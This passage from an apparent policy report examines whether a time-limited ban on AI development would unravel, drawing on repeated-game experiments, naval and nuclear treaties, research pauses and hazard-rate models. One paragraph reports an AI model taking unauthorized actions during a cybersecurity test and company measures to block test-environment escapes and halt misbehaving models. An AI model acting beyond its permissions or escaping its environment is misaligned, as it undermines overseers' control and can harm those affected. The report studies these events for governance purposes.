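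Further sessions varied the number of rounds from two to sixty. Cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the rounds got shorter, and with one-second rounds it nearly matched the rate in continuous play. Payoffs also mattered less when players could react quickly. With eight rounds, the median cooperation rate ranged from zero to 75 percent, depending on the temptation to defect and on how bad mutual defection was. In continuous play, it was at least 81 percent with every set of payoffs.

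Most players still defected at the very end, usually with less than three seconds left. But defection did not spread to earlier in the game in the way the theory predicts. Earlier defections were short, because the partner typically responded within about 0.6 seconds and the defector then usually went back to cooperating.

Friedman and Oprea's explanation builds on Radner's idea that people accept a result close to the best one. Suppose the payoffs in the original table are per year, A complies until it sees B race, and B plans to race from some date that A doesn't know. A would have done best by racing one detection lag before B. By complying, A misses a gain of 2 a year for one lag, then loses 1 a year for another lag until it notices B and responds. Whatever date B has chosen, A's total loss is three times the lag in years, which is 3 for a one-year lag and 0.25 for a one-month lag.

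A party can lose much more by racing too soon. If A races two years before B would have, and the lag is a month, A's payoff is nearly 4 lower than with its best reply, because almost two years of mutual compliance become mutual racing. So when parties react quickly, one that isn't sure when its rival will race loses little by complying to the end and may lose a lot by racing early.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, made Dal Bó's comparison in games where players could react quickly. The 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could switch actions six or seven times a second on a touch screen. Each played 23 games, always with a new partner. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others ended at random with the same average lengths.

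| Average length | Time spent cooperating, fixed end | Time spent cooperating, random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5 percent | 66.9 percent |
| 20 seconds | 63.3 percent | 52.3 percent |

The small difference in the long games was not significant. In the short games, cooperation was clearly higher with a fixed end, the reverse of what Dal Bó had found. Cooperation also lasted closer to the end as players gained experience, the opposite of what happened in games with rounds. In the 60-second games, it broke down an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds in the last five. In the 20-second games, the average fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds.

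Surprisingly, people cooperated less when the end was random than when it was known, which Bigoni and colleagues attribute to how people learn. Some random games end within a second or two, before the victim of a defection has responded, so the defector scores well. The researchers estimate that someone who always defected against a conditional cooperator would earn an average of 0.48 points per second in the short random games and 0.14 in the short fixed games, while two cooperators earn 1 each. Defecting still scored worse than cooperating on average, but people took longer to learn this in the random games. They also ran sessions in which games varied in length but players knew each length in advance, and concluded that unpredictability slowed the growth of cooperation more than the variation in length did.

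For a ban, this suggests that the time it takes to detect a violation may matter more than whether there is an end date. It also shows a weakness of random endings, since the agreement could end before anyone has punished a violation.

### A laboratory race to build AI

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to a ban in subject matter but less like one in structure. Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the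 prize.

The risk from unsafe development fell only on the winner, who could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

The 338 participants in the main analysis often chose unsafe development, even when the risk was high. From round two onwards, they chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players could expect about 7 points each if both always chose unsafe development, and 59 if both always chose safe development. But a player who always chose safe development against a rival who always chose unsafe development could expect only about 5.

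Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that participants' general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Sex, age and nationality did not predict unsafe choices either.

The rival's last choice was a better predictor. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a round in which the rival had chosen it, controlling for the participant's own last choice and position in the race. People who began with unsafe development were also more likely to choose it later. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so this evidence is weaker. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect of the rival's last choice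 was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

The finding in the paper's title has the weakest support. In the most detailed version of the main analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and even this result only just reached significance. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates are reversed, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that falling behind pushes people to take risks, though it may well have that effect.

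The experiment also does not test unraveling, because every race had a random end. Within a single round, two players who both choose unsafe development earn more than two who both choose safe development, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma, and the danger comes only at the end of the race. Still, the experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's speed as well as to the danger, and it gives reason to doubt that even a large private risk would be enough to deter them.

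### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models play repeated games, which may become relevant if governments use them for advice. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against strategies such as tit-for-tat, with the same payoffs as in the original table. They told each model that the game had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round. The models played differently depending on this chance and often mentioned it when explaining their moves. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even where this lost them many points. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main combination of models and chance of ending only once, and used models several generations old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the differences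 between companies are probably weak evidence about current systems.

How a model reasons may matter more than who made it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studied endless games in theory and in simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. In theory, an agent that only predicts its opponent's next move and responds to it should settle into the move that is best for a single round. To sustain cooperation, it must work out the opponent's whole strategy and compare plans for future rounds. The simulations supported this. Neither study included a game with a known last round, so they don't show whether language models would unravel an agreement with a known end date faster than people do.

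### From students to governments

Some of these results probably apply to a ban, because they depend on the structure of the game and not on who plays it. People nearly always stop cooperating when nothing comes afterwards, so governments should expect trouble at the end of a ban if neither side has anything left to lose. Cooperation also falls as the temptation to defect grows or reactions slow down. Scaled to a ten-year ban, the delay in Friedman and Oprea's eight-round version would be 15 months, and the typical reaction time in continuous play would be about five weeks. For the encouraging results to be relevant, inspectors would have to catch violations in closer to five weeks than 15 months.

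The comparison assumes that governments would notice a violation. Players in these experiments saw every move their partner made, so nobody could defect in secret or be wrongly suspected of it. A defection was also easy to reverse. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous games, 82 percent of those who defected before the last ten seconds went back to cooperating on their own, and the partner had lost a fraction of a cent. A government that discovers a secret AI project can't be sure of getting back to where it was. The argument that complying to the end is never far from the best choice requires a limit on the loss from responding late. If a violator might gain a decisive lead, that loss has no limit and the argument fails.

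The money at stake was also small, around $19 for an hour in Dal Bó's experiment, so the players had less reason than a government to pursue every gain. Most were students without much training in strategy. Dal Bó found that economics majors cooperated less than others when the end was fixed, but not significantly less when it was random. Governments employ many people who know the backward-induction argument, so they may act more like the economics majors.

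The hardest difference to allow for between these experiments and a ban is that there would be only one ban. Much of the evidence for unraveling comes from people who had played the same game many times and learned when others defect. Their first games are a closer match. In the three ten-round experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, between 36 and 61 percent of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, and between 14 and 22 percent in its last round. Going by these figures, a ban would be less likely to break down through carefully timed defection than experienced players' games imply, and more likely to never get started. But the players were anonymous students who could not talk to each other, whereas governments would have negotiated for months or years before a ban began and could look at how earlier agreements with an end date had turned out.

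## Arms treaties and research moratoria that had an end date

Few agreements have restrained a dangerous technology and had a date on which they could end. Several lasted at least until that date, which strict backward induction would not predict. Others failed early, but seldom mainly because of the end date. Governments did prepare for the end, however, sometimes in secret.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

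The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. They limited the American and British battleship fleets to 525,000 tons each, Japan's to 315,000, and those of France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or have guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries could not start building one for ten years.

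Finke puts the treaty's minimum length at around 14 years in one sentence and refers to a 24-year period in another. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) supports the shorter figure. The treaty would end on December 31, 1936, if a member had given notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a member gave notice. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline, as Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, confirmed in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. The deadline didn't force Japan to act when it did, because giving notice two weeks late would have extended the treaty by only about two weeks. The 1936 date mattered mainly because no member could leave before it.

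The halt on new battleships was due to end in November 1931, but the powers extended it before it ran out. In the London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they agreed not to start any replacement battleships before 1937, although France and Italy could still build those they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. Battleships were extremely expensive, and governments had little desire to build them after the crash of 1929. Military rivals can therefore extend a temporary halt if they still want its benefits.

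*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes growing opposition to arms limitation among Japanese naval officers, which led to a violent clash within the navy over the London treaty. In 1934 the navy asked for a drastic revision of the Washington system, and the government took up its demands, according to *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017). The main grievance was the ratio that gave Japan three tons for every five of Britain's or America's. Saito, the ambassador who delivered Japan's notice of withdrawal, said that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio and had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*).

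Japanese designers were meanwhile drawing much larger ships. In 1934 and 1935 they produced 24 designs for a new battleship of 49,000 to 68,000 tons, according to Navypedia, a reference site on warships. By October 1935, more than a year before the treaty ended, they had settled the main features of the *Yamato*, including guns of about 18 inches. This was legal because the treaty restricted building and buying ships but not designing them. Japan laid the ship's keel on November 4, 1937, according to WW2DB's *4 Nov 1937*, ten months after the treaty ended.

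Britain was faster, laying the keels of two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day after the treaty expired. The navy minister had told Parliament in July 1936 that Britain would lay them at the earliest moment the treaty permitted (Papers Past, *Naval Building*, 1936). The two ships were to be 35,000 tons each, the old treaty limit, and Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937) reported that at least two more would follow that year.

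From December 1934, Britain, Japan and the United States all knew that the treaty had two years left. None of the three started a new battleship in that time. A battleship took around four years to build, and others would probably have noticed it in the shipyard, so starting a few months early would have gained little. France did exceed its allowance for new battleships when it laid down the *Richelieu* in October 1935, but it was responding to Italy and to Germany, which was not a party to the treaty. Some countries also cheated on a smaller scale. Italy, for example, built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit. Such cheating is more like the minor temptations that Radner's model covers than a race to be first when the treaty ended.

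### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each country announced its own pause, without a treaty or inspectors. The moratorium is probably the closest historical match to a halt in AI development, because two superpowers gave up experiments that each thought could improve its weapons, and neither could be sure what the other was doing.

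All three countries first responded by holding last-minute tests in September and October 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The Soviet Union kept testing until November 3, after the talks had opened, and Eisenhower complained publicly in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).

Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for one year, until October 31, 1959. In August 1959, the United States extended the halt to December 31 because negotiators would otherwise have had less than three weeks between the end of their recess and its expiration. Time magazine reported that Britain did the same and that the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did. On December 29, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that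 the halt would expire in two days. After that, the United States would consider itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance.

None of the three resumed. The moratorium outlasted both of its end dates and continued for another 20 months without one before it broke down.

The American military had prepared for the original date. In 1959 the defense secretary, McElroy, wrote in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that the department had planned a small test series for February 1960 at the earliest and a large one overseas by the middle of that year. Keeping to this schedule would have required committing $30 million to $40 million by the end of October 1959. McElroy thought this unwise before the outcome of the talks was known, so he postponed the large series to the spring of 1961. The department kept its plans up to date and bought only the items that took longest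 to obtain. Doubt about whether the halt would really end therefore led one side to prepare less, which would delay its large series by about a year if testing resumed.

By the summer of 1961, there was less doubt that nuclear testing would resume. Ogle (1985), a scientist who helped run the American tests, traces the change in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. In February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged President Kennedy to resume testing if another 60 days of talks brought no agreement. In a July Gallup poll, supporters of resuming unilaterally outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had held four tests in the Sahara, and the Soviet negotiator warned that more might compel the Soviet Union to test too.

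American officials had also quietly begun preparing to resume testing. In June, they approved work on tunnels at the Nevada test site and charged it to Vela Uniform, a program for detecting other countries' underground explosions. One of them had warned that any disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. By Ogle's count, eight or ten sites in Nevada could have held a full-scale nuclear explosion by the end of the moratorium. In August, a scientific panel told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, that there was no evidence it had, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume.

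In July 1961, Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting that testing would resume. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, was the only one to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. At the end of the month, Khrushchev told the American envoy John McCloy that the decision was still open, and that he had cheered up his scientists by telling them the United States would test first, which would free them to test too. The Soviet government announced on August 30 that it would resume testing, and it exploded 45 devices in the 65 days starting September 1.

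The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because it had dismantled most of its test facilities in the Pacific. This gave the Soviet Union a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric tests, which mattered most for large weapons. Kennedy said in a March 1962 address, reproduced in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the Soviet series had not by itself produced nuclear superiority. But he added that it had given Soviet laboratories a mass of data to work with for two or three years, and that another series could be dangerous if the West did not respond.

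Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Some people had suggested trying once more while keeping the test teams ready, but Kennedy replied that top scientists in a free society would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might or might not take place on an uncertain date. Kennedy (1963), *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, also ruled out another indefinite moratorium. *Time* reported that the government wanted to inspect preparations as well as tests. That would have been far more intrusive than the monitoring stations under discussion in Geneva.

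The testing moratorium had no end date, so an end date can't explain its breakdown. Burr and Montford place the breakdown in the middle of the Berlin crisis, when the military on each side was pressing for tests. But fear that the other side would move first also played a part, as in a preemption game. The Soviet announcement described the United States as on the verge of underground testing and waiting for a pretext. This was self-serving, and Kennedy had in fact decided to hold off until every chance of a treaty was gone, but it was not absurd, given the tunnels in Nevada.

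### A 25-year treaty that became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in March 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. Its members then had to meet and decide by majority vote whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The clause, which the president of the 1995 conference read out (United Nations, 1995), did not include an option to let the treaty end. Graham, a lawyer at the US arms control agency, argued before the conference that the treaty would stay in force if the members failed to agree. The NPT was therefore more like a treaty with a compulsory review than a temporary one.

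The approaching end of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial term, in 1995, does not seem to have pushed countries towards the bomb. In the early 1990s South Africa gave up its bombs and joined the treaty. China and France joined as nuclear powers, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Iraq and North Korea did move towards the bomb, but neither case seems to have had much to do with the treaty's end date. Inspectors uncovered a secret weapons program in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, then reversed the decision before the notice period ended.

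Renewal still took hard bargaining. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, write that there was considerable uncertainty when the conference opened. Many developing countries feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons forever without accounting for them. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking permanence to stronger reviews and a list of commitments, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by September 1996. Arab states also obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Once it was clear that a majority favored indefinite extension, the conference adopted it without a vote.

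So the approaching date gave the weaker members leverage over the stronger ones. Kimball and Rydell think that steps the nuclear powers took before the conference, such as consistent American support for a test ban, probably helped it succeed. But the leverage did not last. The commitments included "utmost restraint" on nuclear testing, but China held a test three days after the conference ended, and France announced a new series of tests the following month.

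An expert in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) believes extending the treaty for only 10 or 25 years would have doomed it. That view fits poorly with the treaty's first 25-year term, when membership grew. Most members had no bomb program and didn't want their neighbors to have one, so they had little to gain from a head start and a lot to lose if the treaty lapsed.

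### The Iran deal and New START

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had several end dates. The main limit on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last about ten years. The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep were to last about fifteen. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb might shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15, because it would have better centrifuges by then.

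President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, with more than seven years left on the centrifuge limit. He called the end dates totally unacceptable, but also objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The end dates were therefore one reason among several, and they mattered because the existing limits seemed worth little given what would happen after they lapsed. Iran kept to the deal for about another year, then exceeded its limits in steps, mostly in the open. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

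An end date can bring on a confrontation because those who enforce the rules are about to lose their means of doing so. Until October 18, 2025, the remaining members of the Iran nuclear deal could use a special procedure to restore United Nations sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in late August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned in September. The three countries might have waited longer if their power to act had not been about to expire.

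New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The Trump administration declined to extend it unconditionally, but the Biden administration agreed with Russia on the full five years just before the treaty was due to expire in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The war in Ukraine explains the suspension better than the end date does, since the treaty still had three years to run.

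In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump declined to prolong it and called for a new and better one, and Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Both countries have spare warheads, which the treaty allowed, that they could load onto existing missiles. But each already has more than enough weapons to destroy the other, so a head start of some months would change little. A buildup of new missiles and submarines would take years to show, so it is too early to judge whether the expiry has started an arms race.

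### Pauses in research

Scientists have paused research and later resumed it in an orderly way. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists better understood the dangers. The request had no end date. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed rules in 1976.

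Nobody seems to have gained much of a lead by cheating during the pause. It was short, the laboratories all worried about their own safety, and those that wanted to publish had to describe what they had done. Competition became fiercer when money was at stake. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. The pause had ended two years earlier, so this violated the rules that replaced it.

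In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. The pause was to last until the government had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. That took until December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process and the NIH lifted the pause. Researchers could not resume immediately, because each project of this kind now needed a special review before it could receive money. A single funder controlled when most of the American work resumed, but nobody has that control over two rival governments. The pause did not bind laboratories in other countries.

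The AI pauses of summer 2026 were much shorter. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach lasted two weeks and covered only some of its training. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by AISI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes what each company changed. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior and halts the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

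Each company decided for itself when to resume. Neither had promised a rival that it would stop, so the pauses don't test whether an agreement would unravel. They do show that companies in a close race will accept a delay of a few weeks after a serious accident. Nolan observes that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted pacing across the industry to be predictable and verifiable rather than ad hoc.

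### What separates the cases

The table gives rough judgments on three conditions that might explain why some of these halts ended in a scramble and others did not.

| Case | Value of a head start | Could others see preparation? | Did the parties expect the halt to continue? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1936 | Modest | Building yes, designs no | Not after 1934 | Open building from the first day |
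| Nuclear tests, end of 1959 | Considerable | Poorly | Uncertain | Nobody tested |
| Nuclear tests, 1961 | Considerable | Poorly | Less and less | Secret preparation and a sudden end |
| NPT, 1995 | Small for most members | Partly | Mostly, in some form | Permanent extension |
| New START, 2026 | Small | Mostly | No | Expired, with no visible rush at first |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Modest | Partly | No, but they expected common rules | Resumed under new rules |

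The two rows on nuclear tests come closest to a controlled comparison. The powers, the weapons and the lack of inspection were the same, yet the moratorium survived its end date in 1959 and failed in 1961, when it had no end date. Expectations had changed by then. In 1959 the Pentagon held back money because the talks might still succeed, but by mid-1961 each side had reason to think the other would soon test. The Berlin crisis had also made relations much worse, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, it suggests that governments' expectations matter more than the date in the text, as the theory implies.

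Rivalry alone doesn't cause a scramble. Britain, Japan and the United States were rivals when they extended the halt on battleships in 1930, as were the United States and Russia when they extended New START in 2021. Each government still thought the limits served it at the time. In the research pauses, by contrast, the people who stopped work shared an interest in the rules for restarting it, and none of them could use a lead to dominate the others.

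These cases provide the least evidence about the value of a head start, which may matter most for general AI. A navy that started building battleships ten months early gained a lead of perhaps ten months. The Soviet Union gained useful data from testing first, but the United States could still respond. None of these leads sped up its own growth, as a lead in AI might. The historical record is therefore weak evidence against the model in which a decisive lead ends the contest.

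Parties that thought a halt might end commonly prepared for it, and hardly any of these agreements restricted such preparation. Japan designed ships, Britain arranged to lay keels, and both superpowers prepared to test nuclear weapons. An agreement to halt AI that covered only training runs would also leave preparation unrestricted. This gap would be wider, since a working data center is closer to a banned training run than a ship design is to a battleship.

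This is a small sample, and the cases are not independent or typical. Four of the five arms agreements concern nuclear weapons, and the United States took part in all of them. Governments seldom sign an agreement they expect to unravel immediately, so the agreements most likely to fail may never have been signed. Successful secret preparation is also less likely to appear in the record. Distrust between governments may lead them to insist on an end date, so dated agreements could fail more often than permanent ones even if the date itself did no harm.

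## Keeping the end date uncertain

If nobody knows which year of a ban will be its last, backward induction has no final year to start from. A government that races this year could then lose the benefits of many later years of compliance. An uncertain end can therefore sustain cooperation that would unravel under a fixed date, as long as the ban is unlikely enough to end in any one year.

### How high the hazard can be

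The hazard rate $h$ is the chance that the ban ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. Let $b$ be the weight a government would give next year if it were certain that the ban would still be in force. Since the ban lasts until then with probability $1-h$, the effective discount factor is

$$\delta = b(1-h).$$

With the original payoffs, compliance needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If $b$ is 0.95, the condition is

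$$0.95(1-h) \ge 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \le 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.95} \approx 0.47.$$

Both sides can therefore keep to a ban that has up to a 47 percent chance of ending each year. At 47 percent, the ban would last only about two years on average, but it could hold under conditions where a ban of exactly ten years would unravel from the first day.

The limit on the hazard falls quickly as the gain from racing alone grows. If a lone racer gains 30 instead of 5, racing now is worth $30 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, and complying is at least as good when $3 \ge 30 - 29\delta$. The discount factor must then be at least 27/29, or about 0.931, so the hazard can be at most about 2 percent a year.

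| Payoff from racing alone | Discount factor needed | Highest hazard per year | Average length of the ban at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 47 percent | 2 years |
| 10 | 0.78 | 18 percent | 5.5 years |
| 20 | 0.89 | 6 percent | 17 years |
| 30 | 0.93 | 2 percent | 50 years |

If the payoff from racing alone is above 41, governments won't comply even when the ban is certain never to end, because a weight of 0.95 on next year is already too low to sustain compliance. So uncertainty about the end date helps little if governments think racing alone would bring an enormous advantage.

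Faster detection raises these limits. If inspectors catch a violation within a month, and a lone racer earns its 30 a year only until then, the highest hazard rises from 2 percent to about 55 percent a year. It does not rise like this if the 30 represents a lead that the racer keeps after being caught.

Below the 47 percent limit, compliance is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose A is willing to comply until B races, but B may race from the first year. With the original payoffs and a hazard of 10 percent a year, A needs to be only 9 percent confident that B won't. At a hazard of 20 percent it needs to be 19 percent confident, and at 40 percent it needs to be 61 percent confident. A ban can therefore become fragile well before the hazard reaches the limit. *Repeated prisoner's dilemma* describes a classroom exercise in which 22 people played with the same payoffs until a die showed six, a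 hazard of 17 percent per round. They cooperated 75 percent of the time, but only three of the 11 pairs kept up mutual cooperation.

Governments may also disagree about the hazard. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, worked out when two players can cooperate fully without either knowing how much the other values the future. The same problem would arise in a ban. A government that puts the hazard at 20 percent might still race because it suspects that its rival puts the hazard at 60 percent and is about to race.

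### Latest dates and rising hazards

A ban whose exact end year is uncertain still unravels if everyone knows the latest date it could end, just as a ban with a fixed end date does.

Even a treaty of unlimited duration would in effect have a latest end date if everyone could calculate when inspection would become hopeless. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch under MIRI's draft would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years.

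A ban can also unravel without any latest date if the parties expect the hazard to rise too far. Suppose they expect it to be 10 percent a year for eight years and 80 percent a year from then on, because researchers will be close to solving alignment. At 80 percent, the effective discount factor is 0.19, and no threat about later years outweighs the gain from racing now. Both sides will race in year nine if the ban is still in force, which makes year eight the last round that matters, and the induction runs back to year one. (Between 47 and about 74 percent, the two sides could still do better than constant racing by taking turns to race, but that would hardly be a ban.)

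A ban that lifts when alignment is solved is likely to have a hazard of this kind. Few people expect the ban to end within a year while the problem looks hard, but many expect it to once most of the problem has been solved.

A short spike in the hazard does much less damage than a lasting rise. For example, suppose a ban can end only when a new government takes office, which happens every fourth year. With the original payoffs and $b=0.95$, both sides can comply even if each change of government has a 77 percent chance of ending the ban, because a ban that survives the change is safe for several years. If a lone racer gains 30, both sides can comply only if that chance is no more than 7 percent.

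In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) studied games in which the chance of continuing falls towards zero without ever reaching it, so eventually each round is almost certain to be the last. According to Benoît and Krishna, the result depends on whether players can restrain themselves by degrees. If they have only a few fixed actions, such as complying or racing, and a single round has only one equilibrium, cooperation is impossible from the start. If they can choose any level of restraint on a continuous scale, some cooperation can survive under three main conditions. Payoffs must change smoothly with the level of restraint, both players must stand to gain from mutual restraint, and the chance of continuing must not fall too fast.

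A small amount of restraint is easy to sustain because, near the level of racing that each side would choose for itself, the benefit of mutual restraint is roughly proportional to its size, while the gain from cheating is roughly proportional to the square of its size. In the simplest case, restraint of $x$ brings a benefit of $x$ and a gain from cheating of $x^2$. If both sides expect restraint of 1 percent next year, and the ban has a 25 percent chance of lasting until then, they can sustain 5 percent this year, because the gain from cheating equals the expected benefit of next year's restraint ($0.05^2 = 0.25 \times 0.01$). If the ban has a 50 percent chance of continuing in the year before that, they can sustain 16 percent in that year, and with an 80 percent chance one year earlier still, they can sustain 36 percent.

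This kind of cooperation can survive even if the chance of continuing falls to a tenth of its previous value every year. The fall is too fast, and cooperation fails, if the number of decimal places doubles each year, from 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.0001 and 0.00000001.

This is somewhat encouraging for agreements that cap the size of training runs, since each side could go slightly above or below the cap. But it holds only if a small violation brings only a small gain. If the last step to general AI is small and its payoff very large, the parties again have only two options, complying or racing.

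### When the parties know different things

Cooperation can survive even if both sides know almost exactly when the game will end. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman showed this for players who know the number of rounds to within one. The published version, *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), gives three conditions:

- The players always know the length to within a fixed number of rounds.
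- With probability $1-\varepsilon$, they know it exactly. They also know that the other knows it, and so on, for a number of layers proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the length of the game.
- The length differs from its average by an amount that is exponentially small.

For a ban of 120 monthly rounds with $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent, the second condition means about six layers of "they know that we know". That is a lot of shared knowledge, but backward induction from the last month to the first would need well over a hundred layers. Neyman's result does not mean that every confusion about the end date would make cooperation possible.

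In the experiment in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke told one player the true number of rounds and the other a number that was five too low. Neither player knew which number they had. If two governments were in this position, with years instead of rounds, a government told "year ten" would know that the ban ends in year ten or year fifteen. If it ends in year fifteen, its rival was told "year fifteen" and thinks the ban might last until year twenty. A rival told "year twenty" would allow for year twenty-five, and so on. Each government knows a latest possible end date, but no such date is commonly known. Racing from the start is still an equilibrium, but so is complying until the second-last year, and many players in the experiment cooperated.

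Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, found something similar for players who each know an upper limit on the game's length but think the other may be overestimating it. If the players are patient and enough rounds remain, they can sustain any outcome that both prefer to the single-round equilibrium.

In *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024), two partners each privately learn their own exit date, and the game ends when the first one leaves. If the dates are independent, cooperation requires no more patience than it would if neither partner knew any date. A partner with two rounds left still cooperates in the first, because the other probably expects to continue and will cooperate in the last round as well. The departing partner then defects in that round.

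This simple pattern fails if the two players are likely to have the same exit date, because a player near its own exit then expects the other to defect next round anyway. For example, if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, the pattern fails once the chance of a shared date reaches one half. Salmi constructs a more complicated equilibrium in which players cooperate for a long time and then begin to defect at random. It works as long as a shared date isn't certain and the game is likely enough to last a long time.

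These theorems are less reassuring for an AI ban than for a business partnership. Salmi measures success by the average payoff over a long game, where one bad round at the end hardly matters. In a ban, the last round could decide who builds general AI first. With the original payoffs, a government that alone knows the last year gets 5 in that year instead of 3, a gain of 2, and its rival gets 0. If racing alone is worth 30 instead of 5, the gain is 27. Both governments would have reason to spend heavily on finding out the date, and to suspect that the other already knew it.

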